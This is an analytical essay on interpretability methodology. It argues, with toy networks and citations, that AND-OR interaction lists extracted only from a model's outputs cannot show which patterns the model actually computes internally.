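Researchers test a circuit by changing signals inside the network. AND-OR extraction uses only the network's outputs, yet papers often present the resulting list as the patterns the model uses. Different lists can account for the same outputs equally well, so the outputs alone don't show which patterns the model uses.

1. The procedure can return two lists that score equally on all its criteria.
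2. The two lists describe different computations.
3. At most one of these descriptions is true of the model.
4. The criteria favour neither list.

So the procedure's output alone does not show that either list is the model's reasoning.

All four premises are open to objections, and some of the objections partly succeed. Two imagined networks help to show where. (The networks and the calculations on them are illustrations, not results from the papers.)

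### Two networks with the same outputs

The film-review score x_1 + x_2, where "boring" and "disappointing" each add 1, can be explained by different lists of effects that are equally short. One list has a separate effect for each word, and another has an AND effect and an OR effect of the pair.

Network A has one unit for each word. A unit's value is 1 when its word is present, and the output is the sum of the two units' values.

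Network B first counts the words present, s = x_1 + x_2, and passes the count to two other units:

$$\text{OR unit}=1-\max(0,\,1-s),\qquad \text{AND unit}=\max(0,\,s-1)$$

Its output is the sum of these two.

| Words present | A: "boring" unit, "disappointing" unit | B: OR unit, AND unit | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| "boring" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "disappointing" | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
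| both | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |

The extraction uses only the last column, so with the same settings and starting values it returns the same list for both networks. A list of two word effects is correct only for A, and a list of an AND effect and an OR effect is correct only for B. A mixture misdescribes both.

Comparing outputs cannot distinguish A from B on any input, even a fractional one such as a word at half strength. When s is below 1, B's units are s and 0, and when s is 1 or more, they are 1 and s − 1. Both pairs add up to s.

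Inside, the difference is easy to find. B's two units have the same values for "boring" alone as for "disappointing" alone, so they carry no information about which word was present, whereas A's units do. Setting one unit to zero also lowers the output in a different pattern for each unit:

| Unit set to zero | Neither word | "boring" | "disappointing" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "boring" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
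| A: "disappointing" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is 1 exactly where the corresponding interaction applies. A list of interactions becomes a testable claim about the inside of a network if we also claim that each interaction has its own component.

The difference affects which edits to the model work. Suppose an engineer wants a review with both adjectives to score no worse than a review with one. Deleting the AND unit does this in B, but deleting either unit in A makes the model ignore a word.

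A unique answer wouldn't be enough to justify the stronger claim. Exclusive or has only one best list, with an OR effect of 1 and an AND effect of −1. A network could compute it by subtracting B's AND unit from B's OR unit. Another could add up these two units:

$$\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)\quad\text{and}\quad\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)$$

The first network responds to word 1 without word 2, and the second to word 2 without word 1. Both give the right output on all four masked samples, so every finished run returns the same list for both, and that list describes the second network incorrectly. A rule that forces a single answer can make the runs agree on a list that is still wrong.

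### Perhaps the runs had not finished

Premise 1 holds only if the two lists score equally. If one BERT run stopped above the lowest loss, the other run's list scored better on the sparsity criterion, and averaging the two lists might have revealed this. Without the losses from Chen and colleagues' experiment, we cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from incomplete optimization.

The objection holds fully for some functions, such as exclusive or and the five-variable example from Chen and colleagues. Each has one best list, so any two finished runs agree on it. The objection fails for x_1 + x_2 and for any other input whose best lists tie.

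*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) names these problems. Estimation error is variation between seeds, datasets or settings, and it includes the effects of unfinished runs. Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with tied lists. A mismatch between the measurement and the claim is a separate problem. The paper's example is a researcher who can read a concept from a network's activations and reports that the network computes it. Someone who finds a short AND-OR list for the second exclusive-or network and reports that the network has an AND unit makes the same kind of mistake, even though the estimate is perfect and the list is unique.

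The paper's remaining category is misspecification, where even the best permitted explanation fits badly. This problem can go unnoticed in AND-OR extraction because its lists fit any table of scores exactly, so a poor choice of building blocks produces a long list instead of a large error.

### Perhaps the lists are two notations

One can write 12 as 3 × 4 or as 2 × 6, and both are correct. Similarly, two separate effects and an AND-plus-OR pair could be two ways of writing the same function. Premise 2 would then fail, because the lists would not contradict each other.

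This objection succeeds if we take the lists to describe only the function. But once a researcher says that the model uses the interactions in them, the lists are different claims about the model, just as "three rows of four chairs" and "two rows of six chairs" are different claims about a room, although both give 12 chairs.

Both lists for x_1 + x_2 imply that each word raises the score by 1 whether or not the other is present, but only one list contains an interaction between the words. Anyone who defends the lists as notations therefore has to give up "the model has an AND interaction between these words" as a claim about the model, because whether the interaction appears depends on the chosen notation.

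Méloux and colleagues define two explanations as conflicting if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. An account of a brain in terms of regions need not conflict with one in terms of cells, because the two simplify differently. Tied AND-OR lists have the same goal and simplify in the same way. But Méloux and colleagues require a mechanistic explanation to include both the algorithm and where it runs, and an AND-OR list doesn't include a location. By this standard, one list doesn't conflict with another until someone claims that the network carries it out.

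Philosophers call the wider problem underdetermination, meaning that several incompatible explanations can fit all the available evidence equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) takes the idea from a 1975 paper by W. V. Quine and treats it as a structural feature of reasoning from finite evidence, not a fault in anyone's method. Méloux and colleagues compare competing explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same results for every experiment. They cite the philosopher Kyle Stanford on whether evidence can, or should, decide such cases.

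Tied AND-OR lists are a harder case than mechanics in that collecting more data of the same kind can't break the tie, since the 2^n masked samples are all there are. They are also easier in one respect, because an experimenter can get other kinds of evidence by opening the network and setting a unit to zero. But such evidence doesn't always single out one explanation. In the small exclusive-or networks that Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively, several algorithms passed even the internal tests.

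### Perhaps the network contains both mechanisms

A network can compute the same score twice. Suppose a network C contains complete copies of A and B and outputs the average of their results. The accurate description of C is the halfway mixture, which assigns an effect of 0.5 to each word, to the pair's AND and to the pair's OR. Each of the two simple lists correctly describes one of C's routes but gives it twice its real weight.

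Yavuz found disjoint sets of neurons that flip the same answer, which suggests that real networks may well contain duplicate routes. So premise 3 is too strong, and should say that at most one of the two lists is a complete and accurate description.

The conclusion survives the correction, since A and B have the same ties as C but only one mechanism each.

Both lists can also be wrong. A network D might have a single unit that counts the negative words and sends the count straight to the output, with no component for either word or for the pair. Setting that unit to zero lowers the output by 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four samples, which matches no single interaction.

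*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) challenges premise 3 more generally by criticising the search for one true decomposition of a network. Drawing on philosophers such as Carl Craver and Sandra Mitchell, it argues that mechanisms span several levels, none more real than the others, and that science often needs several models that divide the same system in different ways. It proposes judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

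This argument is persuasive for descriptions at different levels of detail. "B counts the negative words" and "B adds an OR unit to an AND unit" are both true, and the first is less detailed. But the argument doesn't justify the AND-plus-OR list as a description of A's units. If intervention is one of the tests, the list fails because A has no component whose removal lowers the score only when both words are present.

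### Perhaps one list is likelier

According to premise 4, the criteria favour neither list, but a researcher might have other grounds for choosing between them. Chen and colleagues offer two: simplicity and agreement between models.

A comparison of probabilities shows how much their appeal to Occam's razor can achieve. Let A and B now stand for the hypotheses that a network works like A or like B. After someone observes the scores, the odds between them are

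$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{scores})}{P(B\mid\text{scores})}=\frac{P(\text{scores}\mid A)}{P(\text{scores}\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Both hypotheses predict the scores with certainty, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the scores don't change the odds. Any preference for A comes from the last ratio, which depends on the kinds of networks that training tends to produce.

That ratio could be estimated by experiment. If someone trained a thousand networks on such a score, examined how they worked and found 900 like A, then 9 to 1 would be fair odds that the next one is like A. Chen and colleagues provide no such evidence, and without it, a preference for short lists is a preference about explanations and isn't evidence of how a network works.

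The sparsity loss doesn't measure all kinds of simplicity, either. For x_1 + x_2, the competing explanations have the same loss and the same number of interactions, but a preference for interactions with fewer variables would choose the two separate effects. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues makes this preference attractive. They trained two image classifiers of the same design on separate halves of a dataset and checked which interactions of one also appeared in the other. The shared interactions made up more than 70% of the strength of single-variable interactions, but only about a third for interactions of six variables. Interactions with fewer variables are therefore a better guide to what another network will have learned, but this doesn't show that either network has a separate component for each variable.

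Méloux and colleagues doubt that Occam's razor can decide between competing explanations. They ask whether one should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node. In their experiments, simplicity never singled out one explanation.

Chen and colleagues' joint extraction relies on the other ground, agreement between models. Agreement is some evidence that an interaction is not noise, because when researchers explain two models separately, random leftovers from unfinished runs rarely appear in both.

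It is much weaker against ties. Two networks that both work like A have the same scores, so both can receive the AND-plus-OR list. The models would then share interactions that misdescribe how they both work.

Selecting only the interactions that models share can also exclude some that a particular model uses, so shared interactions are better evidence about the task than about any one model. Suppose one classifier, and no other, has learned to treat a certain studio's name as a sign of a bad film. This affects its classifications, and an auditor would want to know about it. Chen and colleagues would regard the interaction as less faithful because other models lack it. They suggest that unshared interactions may be overfitted, which could well be true here, but an overfitted pattern still affects the output.

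Lou and colleagues measure sharing on a larger scale. For two models, let V_sh be the sum of the effects of one model's shared interactions, and V_non the sum for the rest. Their measure of similarity is the average over prompts of

$$\kappa=\frac{|V_{\text{sh}}|}{|V_{\text{sh}}|+|V_{\text{non}}|}$$

Among the more advanced models they tested, κ was between 61% and 77%, even across model families. They call this heuristic evidence that such models converge on common patterns.

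Ties make κ hard to interpret. If two models both compute x_1 + x_2 and both receive the separate effects, κ is 100%, but if one receives the AND-plus-OR list instead, κ is 0%, although the models haven't changed. The measure also adds up effects before taking absolute values. With shared effects of 3 in total and unshared effects of +10 and −9, κ is 75%, even though the unshared effects are far larger. Lou and colleagues regard these cancelling effects as noise. That is reasonable for predicting the full input's score, but the effects don't cancel on every masked sample.

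### The case for calling them inference patterns

Ren and colleagues in Zhang's group name three properties that interactions should have to justify calling them faithful inference patterns. A few interactions should account for most of the effect, the interactions should match the model's outputs on every masked sample, and the same interactions should recur across inputs of the same category.

The group's wording has varied. *Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN* (2025) says the exact match "assures" that a network can be regarded as "equivalently utilizing" AND-OR interactions. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) want patterns that reflect the network's "true information-processing mechanisms", but conclude only that interactions can "roughly" be regarded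 as patterns the network equivalently uses. Ren and colleagues concede that interactions are hard to call the ultimate explanation of a network, and they list distinguishing memorisation from logical reasoning as an unsolved problem.

The claim is true if "equivalently" means that the network has the same masked outputs as a system that uses the interactions. But in that sense it is true of every tied list at once, so network A equivalently uses two separate words and also equivalently uses an AND and an OR.

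The exact match can't support anything stronger, since even a table of 1,024 random numbers has exact AND-OR lists.

Sparsity is better evidence. A table of random numbers has no short list of interactions, so finding one for a trained network shows that the network's responses to masking have a simple structure. Ties between lists don't weaken this finding, because it depends only on a short list existing.

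Some of the evidence for transfer comes from comparing inputs. Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the 100 interactions that were most often salient across 50 photographs of people with eyeglasses. On average, these covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in a photograph. For 100 three-dimensional models of motorbikes, the figure was 68.7%. We would expect less agreement if the list for each input were arbitrary.

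The significance of high coverage depends on the size of the interactions. Each input had nine variables, which form 9 single-variable sets and 36 pairs. Counting AND and OR separately, that makes 90 interactions, so a dictionary of 100 has room for all of them. If most salient interactions involve only one or two variables, high coverage would be almost automatic. Comparing the coverage with the chance level for sets of each size would show whether this is the case.

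Transfer can also come from the extraction procedure. If every run starts from zero with the same step size, it will return the same tied list for x_1 + x_2 on every photograph, so this consistency doesn't show that the list is the model's reasoning.

Ren and colleagues also defend transfer by arguing that the network would have to encode an enormous number of patterns if the salient interactions differed from one input to the next. But this assumes that the network stores each interaction as a separate pattern, which is the point in dispute. Network D has a single counting unit and no stored patterns for particular words, yet extraction would produce different interactions for different pairs of negative words.

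Zhang and colleagues (2026) anticipate the objection that nobody has located the interactions. They argue that the whole network encodes each interaction, so we shouldn't expect to find it in a particular neuron. They add that interactions transfer between samples and models, while individual neurons don't, and suggest that interactions may therefore be a more fundamental description than neurons.

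This is a fair reply to anyone who demands one neuron per interaction, since a real network may well spread an AND over thousands of neurons. But even if A and B were spread out this way, they would still differ in what the whole network does on the way to its output. The question would still have an answer, although finding it would be harder because an experimenter would have to intervene on groups of neurons.

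The same paper also takes a more modest position, describing the interactions as an analytical lens that is not fully equivalent to the true function the network models. The evidence supports this position well. A short AND-OR list summarises how a model's output changes under masking, and it may help predict which networks will generalise.

### Usefulness as the standard

Paulo and Belrose drew a more cautious conclusion from their own seed experiments. They recommend treating the features of a sparse autoencoder as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. In their view, researchers are looking for useful ways to divide the space into categories, which they can then divide further.

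The more cautious reading makes feature lists less useful for verifying safety. Some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to verify safety properties, for instance that the model will never lie. This works only if the list is complete. If another seed would have produced different features, the absence of a worrying feature from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it. AND-OR lists have the same weakness. For example, the AND-plus-OR list for x_1 + x_2 contains no effect for "boring" alone, even though the word raises the score by 1 in every setting.

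*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* connects this outlook with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. On this view, science aims for empirically adequate theories, meaning theories that get the observable phenomena right. One can accept such a theory without believing what it implies about hidden mechanisms. Someone with this view can use an autoencoder's features for prediction and control without claiming that they are the model's real concepts.

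Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar standard, citing van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein. If an explanation predicts behaviour, allows control or helps with decisions, it may not matter that other explanations do so equally well. They also cite psychological research suggesting that people prefer a single coherent account, so the demand for uniqueness may come partly from this preference.

Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute that depended on this standard. Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway and so give a misleading picture of how a model works. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied, among other things, that the explanation still allowed prediction and manipulation. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute disappears once each side states what its explanation is for.

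For AND-OR lists, prediction and control lead to different verdicts. All tied lists predict the masked outputs equally well, so someone who needs only those predictions can use whichever list is most convenient. (Reproducing the scores from which one computed the list is a weak kind of prediction, though. Accuracy on new wordings would be a better test.)

Control is more demanding. Zhang and colleagues (2026) hope that researchers will one day inspect and adjust networks at the level of interactions. An engineer who tried to remove an AND interaction from A would find no component to remove, while the same edit would work in B. Retraining A could change its outputs in the desired way, but the list would then serve only to specify the goal of the retraining. A constructive empiricist faces the same choice about what counts as a phenomenon. Both lists are adequate for A if only the outputs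 count, but only one is adequate if the results of switching off units count too.

### Which claims need which evidence

In an example from Lou and colleagues, an AND interaction between "strong" and "spatial" raises a model's score for the next word "variation" by 0.87. The score is in log-odds, so this multiplies the odds by about 2.4. The researchers describe the pair as a phrase that the model automatically uses. One can break that description into claims of increasing strength, here for a ten-word input.

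| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This list reproduces the 1,024 scores | One run, and a check of the sums |
| A list of this length is enough | The same |
| No exact list has a lower loss | A linear programme |
| Every lowest-loss list includes this interaction | The range of its effect across tied lists |
| The effect of one word depends on the other | The scores themselves, without any list |
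| The model treats the phrase this way in general | Other sentences, baselines and replacement words |
| The model computes this interaction internally | Interventions on its components |
| The explanation leaves nothing out | The same, plus a search for other routes |

One run fully supports the first two claims. Even an unfinished run does, because a 40-item list that reproduces the scores proves that 40 items are enough. (With error terms or a cut-off, the claim should include the tolerance.)

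The claim that one word's effect depends on the other is stronger, but the split doesn't affect it. For any fixed choice of which other words are present, one computes

$$v(\text{both})-v(\text{"strong" only})-v(\text{"spatial" only})+v(\text{neither})$$

The result is zero if the two words act independently in that setting. With eight other words, there are 256 settings, and the stored scores cover all of them. For x_1 + x_2 the result is always zero, whichever tied list an extraction returns. The result is therefore better evidence than any single list that a model combines two words. The calculation is still worth repeating with another baseline.

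Lou and colleagues extracted their interaction from one prompt, so a claim about the phrase in general would require testing other inputs. One test is whether "strong spatial" still raises the score for "variation" in other sentences. Another is whether "marked spatial" works as well. If it does, the model may be responding to the phrase's meaning rather than its exact words.

Supporting the claim that the model computes the interaction requires testing its internal components. If the AND reading is right, disabling some component or group of components should lower the score by about 0.87 when both words are present and have almost no effect when either is missing. Copying the component's activation from an input with both words into an input with only one should raise the score by about as much. Failure to find such a component would not disprove the claim, since the search may have missed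 it or other parts of the network may have compensated. A component with a different pattern, such as an effect whenever "strong" is present, would support another list.

Even when an intervention succeeds, several algorithms can still fit the result. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests from the theory of causal abstraction, which requires a high-level explanation to account for all of the network's low-level states. Leaving out a component would then require a causal justification. They also recommend testing an explanation against several independent criteria instead of optimising for one.

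When people say "the model's reasoning", they usually mean the last claim in the table, and nobody has established that claim for an AND-OR list from a large language model. This matters little to a researcher looking for hypotheses, even if the list turns out to be one of several. It matters more for the explanations that concern Mahale, which companies file with regulators. A filing that attributes a decision to a phrase makes at least the claim about internal computation, so a list from a single run isn't enough to support it.
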